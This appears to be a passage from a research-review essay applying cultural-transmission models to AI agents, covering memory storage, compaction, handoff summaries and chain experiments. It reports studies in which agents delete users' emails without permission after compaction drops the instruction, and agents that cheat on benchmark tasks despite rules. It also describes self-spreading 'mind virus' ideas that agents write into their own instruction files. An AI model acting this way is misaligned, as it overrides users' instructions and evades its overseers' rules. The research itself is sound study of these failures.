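Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, compared the two explanations in a simulation. They placed 100 items at random in a square, where the position of an item stands for two of its features, such as the length and width of an arrowhead. In each round, new items replaced the old ones under one of several rules:

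- When each new item copied a random old one with small errors, the average position wandered without end.
- When each new item copied the better of two old ones, with "better" meaning closer to the centre, the group settled near the centre.
- When each new item started from a random old one but tended to shift towards the centre, the group also settled there, although nothing copied accurately and no item had an advantage.

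Accurate copying alone therefore did not keep the group in one place. When Acerbi and colleagues combined it with shifts towards the centre, the shifts determined where the group settled, and accurate copying helped keep it there.

These simulations also suggest how to recognise each process in real data. With selective copying, new items differed from their sources by about the same amount throughout, and larger groups settled faster because they contained better items to copy. With shifts towards an attractor, the changes were large at first and then shrank, and group size had no effect. By this test, the arrowhead and fishing-net experiment, in which larger groups improved more, suggests selective copying. Word meanings and spellings are more likely to involve rebuilding. Claidière and colleagues regard the balance between the two as an empirical question whose answer may vary from case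 to case.

Acerbi and colleagues built the attractor into their simulation, so the simulation cannot explain why neighbouring groups with similar minds have different customs. Copying the majority can explain this, because it preserves whichever variant is already common. Supporters of attractors reply that what people find natural also depends on their surroundings and existing customs. For example, the sounds in English words change predictably when Hawaiian speakers adopt them, because Hawaiian has fewer consonants. This reply is convincing for borrowed words, but it explains less when the alternatives are equally easy to learn and use.

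Some children's games have lasted for a very long time, even though players outgrow them within a few years. The anthropologist Olivier Morin, whom Acerbi and colleagues cite for this example, sees such traditions as evidence that appealing content matters more than faithful imitation. But a game could last either because children copy its rules accurately or because they reinvent the parts they have forgotten.

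One way to test whether learners are passing content on or rebuilding what they find natural is to start several chains with different content. Chains that end up alike suggest rebuilding, while lasting differences suggest that something is being passed on. The chains have to be long enough to tell these apart. In the example with a uniform prior and 100 observations per learner, two chains that started at 90% and 10% would still be at 83% and 17% on average after ten steps. An experimenter who stopped there might conclude that the difference was permanent, although it would shrink to 1% of its original size after about 230 steps.

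## Which assumptions of these models hold for AI instances?

Unlike a learner in a transmission chain, an AI instance can often open the original note, however many sessions have passed since another instance wrote it. Each quantity in the models still has a counterpart in current AI systems, though not always an exact one:

| Quantity | In people and animals | In AI instances |
|---|---|---|
| Copying rate | Conversations, lessons, chances to observe | How often an instance reads another's notes or work |
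| Forgetting rate | Fading memory, departure, death | End of a session, compaction, expiry or deletion of a note |
| Fidelity | Chance of learning a variant correctly from one carrier | Chance that the text stays intact and the instance that reads it acts on it |
| Group size | People who share information | Instances that read the same records, with a discount for errors they have in common |
| Prior | Knowledge, perception, limits on memory | The weights, plus any instructions that every session loads |

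### How often do instances copy one another?

Copying is easy to count in teams of coding agents because their software records which earlier version each attempt starts from. *CORAL* (2026) examined four agents that made 596 attempts at an engineering task, and 36% of these attempts built on another agent's work. If the agents had chosen at random from everything the team had produced, the figure would have been about 75%, so they favoured their own work. Of the attempts that built on another agent's work, 17% led to an improvement, compared with 9% of all attempts. The agents may have borrowed the most promising work, so the difference doesn't prove that copying caused the improvements.

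Such teams come close to meeting Henrich's disputed assumption that learners can find the best performer, because an agent can see whose work is best when software scores every attempt.

GitHub's Copilot loads a project's recent memories into every new session, so a new instance receives a note about the testing shortcut even if no other instance is using it. While that note exists, the copying threshold from the office equation does not apply.

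Some instances hardly copy each other at all. In Claude Code, a main instance can hand part of its task to helper instances called subagents, but according to Anthropic, most subagents do not load the notes from the main conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can turn past sessions into memories, but by default it waits until a session has been idle for six hours, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Instances working at the same time therefore can't learn from each other's current sessions this way until hours later.

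### What do current systems discard?

Some models, such as that of Wakano and colleagues, assume that individuals keep everything they know until they die. This assumption fits an AI instance better than it fits a person, at least if the session ends before compaction.

Stored notes disappear more selectively. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes forgetting by age, by frequency of use and by importance. Forgetting by age can mean a fixed expiry date or gradual decay. MemoryBank is an example of gradual decay. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a design inspired by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, with memories that weaken over time. Forgetting by frequency resembles the simulation by Ammar and colleagues. Forgetting by importance has no counterpart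 in the models above, because it relies on a judgement of a note's value, possibly before any instance has used it.

Commercial systems combine these rules with limits on size. Codex periodically merges its notes, which OpenAI calls consolidation. By default, this step includes only the 256 most recent notes and leaves out any that have gone unused for more than 30 days. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that a store in Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers, holds up to 2,000 memories. Once the store is full, no more can be added, but the existing ones remain readable. In a busy project, Codex would therefore tend to lose old variants, while a full Anthropic store would keep them and exclude new ones until someone removed or merged some entries.

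*Selective Forgetting* (2026) reports that research on agent memory has focused mostly on writing and reading, and less on principled removal. Many systems delete nothing when storage is cheap. Their instances forget when they fail to retrieve a note, so a behaviour can fall out of use while its record remains in the store. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlimited memory growth also makes agents perform worse, because errors spread through the memory.

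Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, tested scheduled forgetting in teams of four agents that worked on the same problem and could read one another's solutions and scores. Three times during a run, the software erased every session and all earlier solutions except the best one, from which all four agents then restarted. Over four tasks, these teams did 10% better on average than four agents that worked separately and kept their histories, at the same cost.

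To isolate the effect of forgetting, Tan and colleagues also took teams that had stopped making progress on a programming contest problem and ran them for another 30 attempts per agent. Teams that kept their history improved by 1.4%, and teams that forgot it improved by 9.2%. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind and the results varied widely. As the agents' sessions grew, their edits had shrunk from about 150 lines to 30, which suggests that their past attempts were holding them back. The schedule works because the best solution already contains most of what the team has learned. The testing shortcut would survive such a reset only if it were part of the solution.

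### Exact copies and rewritten ones

Software can copy a note character for character, which changes what the chain models predict. In the example with a uniform prior, where each programmer watched ten changes by the one before, average use of the quick tests fell from 90% to 56% in ten steps. If every newcomer instead read the same record of the first programmer's ten changes, the average would stay at 83% however many newcomers followed. Any accident in the record would also last. If it happened to show the quick tests in only seven of the ten changes, every reader would estimate 67%.

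In practice, many systems rewrite what they store. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex's memory files include summaries of earlier sessions, and teams should keep rules that must always apply in the project's own documents. When Claude Code's memory index nears its size limit, the software prompts the model to shorten it by merging or dropping entries. Even Copilot may rewrite useful memories when renewing them, since an agent renews a memory by storing it again.

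Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a more extensive kind of rewriting, a scheduled process called dreaming. It reviews sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns across agents, including recurring mistakes and workflows that several agents have converged on, and reorganises the notes. Because dreaming searches for what many sessions have in common, it should favour common variants over rare ones, much as conformity does in people.

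The result that a chain of learners ends at the prior applies to these rewritten notes. It assumes that all learners share one prior, which is doubtful for people but close to true for instances of one model that load the same instructions. However, Codex lets users choose separate models for extracting and merging memories, so the notes may drift towards the prior of the model that writes them, even if another model reads them. If a developer replaces the weights, the prior of every instance changes at once.

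An instance may read an intact note and still not adopt the behaviour it describes. Anthropic warns that Claude may not follow its instruction files strictly, especially when they are vague or contradictory, and that it follows long files less reliably. Fidelity is therefore the product of several probabilities. If the exception for the configuration file has a 90% chance of staying in the note, and an instance that reads the full note applies the exception 80% of the time, the fidelity is 72%.

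### Can an operator make every instance forget?

Candia and Uzzi's model leaves out the flow from records back to conversation, but AI instances usually learn this way, so an operator who wants them to forget a behaviour has to deal with its records. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) gave administrators a switch that turns memory off for a project. Copilot then stops reading the project's stored facts but doesn't delete them, though they presumably still expire as normal after 28 days without use.

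Deleted notes may be recoverable too. Anthropic's managed stores save a version of a memory every time it changes. These versions remain after the memory is deleted and are normally available for at least 30 days. An operator can write an old version back into the store, and any later session that reads it can become a carrier. The models of human culture include nothing equivalent.

Deletion can also miss some of the information. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed 456 secrets in long conversations, along with messages that hinted at them. Even after a language model picked ten additional messages to delete, out of 20 candidates, a reader could still recover 39 to 76% of the secrets from the surviving traces. The reader received these traces directly, so an agent that had to search for them might recover less. Asking an agent to forget can have even less effect. According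 to Microsoft, such a request in VS Code only marks a shared memory down and does not permanently delete it.

The earlier estimates of chance loss left out shared events such as a complete erasure. If one happens every two years on average, the expected time to loss in the office of 100 with a four-day memory falls from over a million years to about two years. In the office of 20, it falls only from about seven months to about five and a half.

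### How many independent learners are there?

A team of AI instances can have far less variety in its ideas than its size suggests. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 openly available models, in teams of up to 30 instances of the same model. They split each error into a part shared by all instances of the model on that question and a part specific to that answer.

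Let *ρ* be the shared part's proportion of the variation in errors. A team of *N* instances is then worth

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*]

independent ones when someone averages their answers. The median *ρ* was 0.906, so 30 instances counted as about 1.1. Averaging the answers of 30 instances reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. It would have reduced it by 74 to 79% if the instances had shared no bias on any question. Discussion didn't help much either. After three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, while the shared error was almost unchanged.

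These were fairly small models that answered without extended reasoning, so the figure may not apply to the most capable agents. But high correlations are common elsewhere. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports values of *ρ* between 0.53 and 0.97, so even an unlimited number of instances would count as between 1.0 and 1.9 independent ones. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of one model also failed together unusually often when judging a teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi, mostly because some teammates were harder to judge than others.

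Fortuna and Bertalanič found no correlation between instances' errors once they fixed the question. So the right number to use depends on the prediction:

- The strength of drift still depends on the actual number of instances, provided that they choose and forget independently in a given situation.
- Majority copying corrects only mistakes that vary between instances. If instances all misread the same 30% of notes, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many instances vote, compared with 78% for just three learners whose mistakes are independent.
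- Henrich's model needs exceptional results for others to copy. Suppose that 90% of the variance in learners' results is common to all of them. The spread *c* that a larger group can exploit then falls to √0.1, or about a third, of its value. A skill with *a*/*c* = 5, which 83 independent learners could maintain, would require about four million instances.

The last figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *a* or *c* for skills that agents learn from one another, but it shows that a large population of identical models could be a poor source of new techniques.

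Using different models helps less than one might expect. In the Fermi experiment, 30 answers from different models counted as about 1.7 independent ones, and no mixed team significantly outperformed the best single-model team. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer or were more accurate, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that when 12 leading models from four companies proposed scientific hypotheses, answers from different companies' models were almost as similar as repeated answers from one model.

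AI instances' discoveries also overlap. In *TIDE* (2026), agents that worked in parallel without sharing information kept finding the same couple of obvious problems. Something similar happens when people use AI to look for security flaws in Linux. Willy Tarreau, a software developer quoted by Willison (2026), said that the kernel's security list now received duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. Some of this is due to volume, since the list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and 20 times as many reports make about 400 times as many pairs that could match. But according to Linux's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same AI-discovered bug on the same day, which volume alone explains less well.

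Different histories can make instances of one model less alike. In *CORAL*, more than half of the terms describing each agent's strategies were unique to that agent. All four agents still reached the same best score on the engineering task.

### Adding rediscovery to the equation

If instances tend to have the same ideas, one of them may work out a lost behaviour again without copying it. The basic equation for copying and forgetting can include this. Let *v* be the rate at which an instance that lacks the variant discovers it alone. The share of carriers then changes at the rate

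d*x*/d*t* = *b* *x* (1 − *x*) + *v* (1 − *x*) − *m* *x*.

As an illustration, with numbers that are not estimates for any real system, let *b* be 0.3, *m* 0.5 and *v* 0.05. The ratio *b*/*m* is 0.6, so copying alone can't maintain the variant, and with *v* = 0 it disappears. With rediscovery, the share settles where

0.3*x*² + 0.25*x* − 0.05 = 0,

which gives *x* = 1/6. At that point, copying and rediscovery each replace half of the carriers who forget. Without any copying, the share would be 1/11, so copying still matters below the threshold. It nearly doubles the number of carriers that rediscovery produces.

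| Rediscovery rate *v* | No copying | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 4% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 17% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 39% | 62% |

The long-run shares in the table assume that *m* is 0.5 throughout. If instances rediscover the variant at any positive rate, its share never settles at zero, so persistence and loss are no longer sharply separated. Modest rediscovery makes little difference when copying alone is fast enough to maintain the variant.

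A note that automatically loads into new instances enters the equation in the same way as rediscovery, because its effect does not depend on the number of carriers. Suppose that instances without the shortcut learn it from a note at a rate of 0.45, with *b* and *m* as in the first example. If they also rediscover it at a rate of 0.05, 57% use it in the long run. If they never rediscover it, 55% do. The two cases differ little while the note exists, but if someone deletes it, the share falls to 17% with rediscovery and to zero without it.

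The equation uses the same rediscovery rate, *v*, for every behaviour, but instances of one model probably find some behaviours almost every time and others almost never. An average rate of 5% could describe a model that always rediscovers one behaviour in twenty and never rediscovers the other nineteen. The equation would then predict, wrongly in all twenty cases, that each behaviour survives in a sixth of the instances.

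### What researchers would need to measure

Predictions based on storage rules need the least adjustment, because a modeller can find the expiry date, size limit or renewal rule in a system's documentation and work out which notes it is likely to drop. Text that AI instances rewrite should also drift towards a shared prior, though how fast it drifts and where it ends up will depend on the AI model and its instructions. The sharp threshold for copying applies only where instances learn a behaviour from one another's current work and can neither find it in a lasting record nor rediscover it.

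Predictions about group size need new measurements of *ρ* from agents that use tools and have different histories, because isolated answers to estimation questions may not represent such agents. A log of which files an instance opened is not enough to measure copying rates, since an instance may read a note and ignore it, or do what the note recommends for other reasons. Researchers could give the same task to instances with and without the note. The instances without it would show how often the model finds the behaviour by itself, and the difference between the two groups would show how much the note adds.

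## How much survives when one AI agent leaves a written summary for the next?

When an AI agent takes over a half-finished job, it usually starts from a short summary written by the previous agent. Compaction also makes an agent continue from a summary, but within a single session. Codex's command-line tool prompts the model for a "handoff summary for another LLM" (large language model), according to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026).

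If the successor fails on a real project, it is hard to know whether the previous agent never understood the problem or understood it but left something out of the summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, could tell these cases apart by using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden but exactly defined rules.

### Eight lives in an unfamiliar world

In one of these worlds, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one other move first. If the agent takes too long, everything stops. At the start, the agent knows none of this, not even the goal.

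An attempt, which Liu calls a life, ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops the world. The agent's progress is shown on a row of five marks, and its score is the highest mark it reaches. The rules stay the same from one life to the next, but the layout and starting values change, so a memorised sequence of moves hardly ever works twice.

For every world, a designer's note states all the rules in at most 300 characters, or roughly 50 words. Liu kept only worlds where adding this note turned failure into success. The model deepseek-v4.1-flash reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without the note and 95.8% with it. An agent that had worked out the rules would therefore have room to pass them all on, although some designer's notes that contained every rule failed until Liu reworded them.

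Liu then compared two ways of learning a world over eight lives. In one, a single agent plays all eight and keeps its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents plays one life each. Every agent after the first starts with a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor, and after its life writes a new note based on the old one and its own experience. The single agent and the chain face the same starting situations in the same order.

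The table shows average scores out of 5. The scores for the chain and the single agent cover lives five to eight, when there had been time to learn:

| Model | No information | Chain | Single agent | Share of learning missing from the chain | Lives the single agent needed to match the chain's eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 4.1 |
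| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | 2.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | 3.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | 3.0 |

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. With gpt-6.1-sol, for example, the single agent gained 4.41 − 1.96 = 2.45 marks from its history, and the chain gained 0.64 marks (26%) less. By its eighth life, a typical chain had reached the level of a single agent after about four lives, and the chains were still improving.

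The two strongest models lost the smallest shares of what they learned, but ability alone does not explain the differences. A single gpt-5.6-luna agent learned more from its history than a single gpt-6-luna agent did, yet the gpt-5.6-luna chain lost 48% of that learning, while the gpt-6-luna chain lost 30%.

### Why summaries of summaries cost the most

A chain differs from a single agent in three ways. A new agent takes over each time, the record of the past is cut to 300 characters, and most writers work from an earlier summary. To separate these effects, Liu ran two more kinds of chain. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives, with every screen and action, instead of a note. In the other, agents still played from a 300-character note but could read the complete record when writing the next one.

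Let *M* be the single agent's score and *R* the ordinary chain's. Let *F* be the score of the chain that passes on the full record, and *C* the score of the chain in which only the writers read it. The total loss is then

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*).

- *M* − *F* is the cost of changing the agent.
- *F* − *C* is the cost of compressing the full record into 300 characters once.
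- *C* − *R* is the extra cost of writing each summary from the previous one.

Liu measured all three for three of the models, each on the ten worlds where it had lost the most:

| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

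Changing the agent did not clearly hurt results. With gpt-6-astra, new agents that read the record did slightly better than the agent that had played every life. Repeated compression accounted for 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra and 70% for gpt-6.1-sol, so these two models regained most of the loss when the writers could read the record, although the next agent still received only 300 characters. Repeated compression accounted for 40% of the loss for gpt-5.6-terra, because this weaker model also lost a lot when it summarised a full record.

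The percentages probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. The 82% is high partly because the new agents' advantage of 0.49 marks reduces the total. Liu also chose the worlds for their large losses, and some of those losses may have been bad luck that would not recur in a new run. Over all 56 worlds, access to the record regained 0.39 of gpt-6.1-sol's 0.64 lost marks, or 61%. For gpt-6-astra, access to the record regained 0.45 of 0.54 lost marks on the 29 worlds Liu tested.

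The record helps because an agent often can't work out a rule from one life alone. Suppose a lamp blinks in one life and glows dimly in the next, and an agent must compare the two signals to learn which dial setting each stands for. The agent that sees the blinking has no reason to mention it in its note, so its successor has nothing to compare the dim lamp with. A writer who can read about both lives can work out the rule and include it in the note.

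The programmers who passed on a running total of test results had the same advantage. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) credits Beppu and Griffiths with the general result that if each member of a chain passes on its complete beliefs, the chain learns as much as one learner with all the evidence. Liu's ordinary notes contained conclusions without most of the evidence, and under those conditions a chain also tends to drift towards its prior.

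Longer notes could make up for some of the missing evidence. On its ten hardest worlds for handoffs, gpt-6.1-sol's chain scored 1.65 with 300 characters, 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, but no higher with 3,000. With access to the record, it scored 3.47 with only 300 characters. Changing the writer's instructions hardly helped. Asking it to revise the old note instead of writing a new one raised the score to 1.98, and asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it to 1.57.

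The loss also depended on how hard a world was for the model. The chain lost 0.03 marks in worlds that a single gpt-6.1-sol agent solved within two lives, 0.62 in worlds that took it three or four lives, and 1.01 in worlds that took it longer or that it never solved. Weaker models lost little in the worlds that were hardest for them, because they had learned little there to pass on. A better model may therefore solve today's handoff problems but have the same trouble on harder tasks.

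### What happens to a single fact?

Liu also had a model check each note against a list of facts about the world. If a fact was correct in one note, it was correct in the next 89% of the time for gpt-6.1-sol and 87% for gpt-6-astra. If a fact was missing from one note, it appeared in the next 14% of the time for gpt-6.1-sol and 15% for gpt-6-astra.

The formula for habits that people repeatedly acquire and drop, which gave the long-run share of users for the rhyme and the checklist, also fits these notes quite well. For gpt-6.1-sol, it predicts that the share of correct facts should settle near

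0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 56%.

The predicted share of facts that survive is 54% for gpt-6-astra. In the experiment, both models' notes levelled off at about 50% of the facts, though a designer's note fit all of them into the same space.

The share of correct facts can stay stable even if the same facts do not last. At a retention rate of 89% per handoff, a correct fact has about an even chance of surviving six handoffs without interruption. This estimate assumes every fact is equally at risk, but some facts probably survive nearly every handoff while others soon disappear.

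The experiment also shows that a behaviour may neither persist nor be lost, because no agent ever discovers it. A model that counts carriers can register a loss only if an agent once had the variant. Much of what Liu's chains lost consisted of scattered observations from which a later agent could have worked out a rule, so it was never a variant. Suppose that three coding agents in a row each see the quick tests miss a mistake after a change to the configuration file. If each treats it as an accident and leaves it out of the summary, no agent discovers the exception, and the count of its carriers stays at zero.

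Finished knowledge is easier to hand over. In *GlossoGen* (2026), AI agents invented languages and taught some of them to new agents, including agents that could not have built such a language themselves. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave chains of agents messages with twelve facts, such as people's roles, quantities and deadlines, and told each agent to pass on the complete message. After six handoffs, a strong model conveyed at least 97.3% of the facts in every format Zeng tried. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

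### Why did chains of people do better?

Liu based the design on an experiment in which people seemed to lose almost nothing from one player to the next. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight and had them play ten unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game and then left a message for the next player. The message box already contained the text the player had received, which they could edit, extend or delete. Each player's bonus depended partly on how well the next player did.

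The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person playing alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives. The median message grew from two sentences to six. The message often survived even when a player did badly, and the next player could sometimes finish the whole game.

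The tasks differed, so these results don't show that people are better at handoffs than AI agents. Tessler's players had two lives to understand a game, and six sentences would often exceed Liu's limit of 300 characters. Liu also changed the starting situation every time, so agents could not pass on a route. The comparison with solo players was also imperfect, because solo players continued from the last level they had reached, while each new member of a chain started from the beginning. Tessler and colleagues add that people with unlimited lives may explore differently, and that an editable message may itself prevent knowledge from being lost.

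AI agents have also improved over generations in a version of the human experiment. In *Language and Experience* (2025), which ran for ten generations, each agent played a game for two lives and then wrote advice for its successor. Later generations did significantly better than the first overall, but in two of the ten games they occasionally fell behind earlier ones. The paper attributes these setbacks to the fragility of learning from a single teacher.

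Nobody has yet tested people in Liu's worlds. The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that the losses would be as large in software engineering, where an agent can often recover information from files its predecessor left behind. All six models came from two companies. Liu ran the chain with the full record only on each model's ten worst worlds, so the split between the causes is less certain than the overall loss.

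### Retelling the important parts

An agent's instructions can matter as much as its ability to copy. Zeng's agents had to pass on everything, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, asked agents to share "the important parts" of a news article about library renovations. The article contained 26 trackable details. After 100 retellings by Gemini 3.0 Flash, an average of 8.8 (34%) remained.

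Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps, after which the number of surviving details hardly changed. The agents tended to preserve the main names and places, while quotations, sources and expressions of doubt dropped out. If every detail had been equally likely to disappear at each step, the number would have kept falling. A final request to present the information to a human reader did not bring the missing details back.

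Telling agents to be accurate can hide this tendency. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which agents were told to pass on a rumour "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the content drifted from the original significantly faster.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured how strongly such chains pull different texts towards the same result. They started with 20 texts by people, including scientific abstracts, and passed them through 50 steps with each of six models. At every step, they scored the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They then fitted a straight line to the scores at the beginning and the end:

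final score = *I* + *s* × initial score.

The slope *s* is the share of the initial differences that remains after 50 steps. The attractor is the score that the chain leaves unchanged, so setting the final score equal to the initial one gives

attractor = *I* / (1 − *s*).

For example, if *I* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.4, texts that start at 0 and 1 end at 0.3 and 0.7, and the attractor is 0.5. Perez and colleagues define the attractor's strength as 1 − *s*, which is 0.6 here.

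Attraction was strongest when agents continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it without changing its meaning. Among the four properties, it was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell towards zero. Results from a single handoff can be misleading. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was at first less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's output was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. The exact values may not apply to current models, which are far more capable.

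### What compaction drops

An instruction not to do something is especially easy to lose, because an agent can continue its task without it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user told it to. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of those sessions it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

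The summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). When the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 2 sessions (8%). In most sessions without the instruction, the agent still did not delete emails, so good behaviour does not prove that an instruction survived.

In larger tests, which mainly used openly available models, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. They usually did better when the instruction came near the end of the conversation. Wang and Zhang's team also had a small model collect instructions from the user's messages in a separate list, which the software attached to each summary. The list preserved over 90% of the instructions.

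Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that more capable agents also lose instructions. They gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Agents wrote each summary from the one before, so a lost rule seldom came back.

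After ten compactions, 36% of the rules were left. Less than 3% would have been left if every rule had faced the same risk of being dropped at every compaction. The difference is partly because some models drop more rules than others. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 and never dropped all three. The missing rules do not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

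For models with a context of a million tokens, the timing of compaction hardly affected how well they did the task itself. They could reread their files to find out what they had done, but the rules were not in those files. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. The testing shortcut and its exception are instructions on how to work, so they belong to one of the groups that summaries are most likely to drop.

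### Records can keep mistakes too

Faithful copying preserves errors as well as facts. In some of Zeng's chains with the small model, a program replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff. Three handoffs later, the wrong name was still there in 83 to 100% of those chains, depending on the format, because nothing else in the message contradicted it. In Liu's experiment, when a note contained a wrong fact, the next note repeated it 60% of the time with gpt-6.1-sol and 49% with gpt-6-astra. The next note corrected the error only 16% and 20% of the time, respectively. Wrong facts made up only about 5% of all facts in late notes.

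A mistake may even return after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty rule from its memory, and the software stores a record of what the agent did. If another agent later draws lessons from that record, it may derive the same rule. Deleting the rule is therefore not enough to remove it from the group while records of its use remain.

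The researchers tested four kinds of memory on simulated household, shopping and science tasks, with three models and ten rounds of practice. Agents that stored records of past attempts succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks on average. Those that stored only the rules they had derived succeeded in 49.0%, and those that stored both in 49.3%. The best agents succeeded in 59.9%. They stored the records, derived advice from them for the current task when this seemed useful, and then discarded the advice. In a direct comparison, keeping the advice for later tasks lowered success in all four settings, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

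This agrees with Liu's finding that agents do better when they return to the record than when they build on old conclusions, but it does not prove that reproduced errors caused the difference. In most of the six settings that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou examined, rules were more likely to be linked to lower success if they were derived from records in which agents had used other such rules. But the same pattern could arise if agents retrieve certain rules when tasks are hard.

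Stored rules can also help if they are correct. In a separate experiment with 30 tasks, an agent completed 40% with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with incorrect ones. A note that gives the full testing shortcut, including its exception, would therefore be worth keeping. A note without the exception would lead to many records of quick tests that worked, and later agents could derive the same incomplete rule from those records.

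## Do ideas and habits that AI agents pass to one another last?

An agent that takes over a job has a reason to keep what its predecessor wrote. Agents that meet briefly or work side by side can also pick up ideas and habits that nobody asked them to keep. Experiments in 2026 showed that some of these spread fast. It is harder to tell whether they last, because the agents could often still see the source of the behaviour when the experiment ended.

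### Ideas that outlive a context

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that, like chain letters, lead any agent that adopts them to pass them on. In their main test of persistence, agents exchanged messages in pairs. Each agent worked in short sessions on its own isolated computer, and the software wiped the agent's context after each one, leaving only its files. One was a memory file, which started empty. Another described the agent's character and goals, and the software loaded it into the agent's instructions at the start of each session. Agents could rewrite both files.

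The researchers put an idea into the first agent's instructions file and let that agent meet others that had never come across the idea. A language model then read the new agents' files. It counted an agent as a carrier if the files contained something the agent was likely to pass on in its next session, even if this was no longer the original idea. The carriers began their next session with an empty context and met further new agents. The longest chains had ten steps.

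The researchers checked what had become of the content by letting carriers read their own files and then asking them questions designed to reveal the original idea. In some chains, the answers showed less and less of that idea, even though new agents became carriers as often as before. A message about the rights of AI systems ended up as a request that agents take one another seriously. Another, about American dominance in technology, turned into a remark about the type of processor and operating system that the agents ran on. Anyone who only counted carriers would have concluded that the original ideas were still spreading.

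Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the changes. New agents already had default instructions and were often reluctant to overwrite them, so they added the new idea to the old text and the two merged. Agents also retold the idea in their own words, which usually shortened it and often shifted it towards something they found more acceptable. Both fit the prediction that rewritten text drifts towards the prior, since merging moves an idea towards the instructions loaded in every session and retelling moves it towards what the model's weights make likely.

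If rewriting causes the drift, exact copying should prevent it. The ideas that stayed mostly intact over many steps were ones that agents copied at least partly word for word. But these ideas were not typical, because the researchers had used a language model to improve them over many rounds and had selected those that did best over two steps. Many of the selected ideas still lost their content in longer chains, so two steps were too few to tell which ideas would last.

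*Mind Viruses* used direct messages, but content can also travel between personal assistants that never contact each other, through documents their users share. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that when such assistants had to reproduce a text from memory, they summarised it, reworded it or left parts out, so it degraded with every step. The main experiments instead put a fresh copy of the original in each new document, and the text reached 60 to 80% of the agents in larger simulations, along chains of up to eight steps.

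### How many agents does a carrier have to meet?

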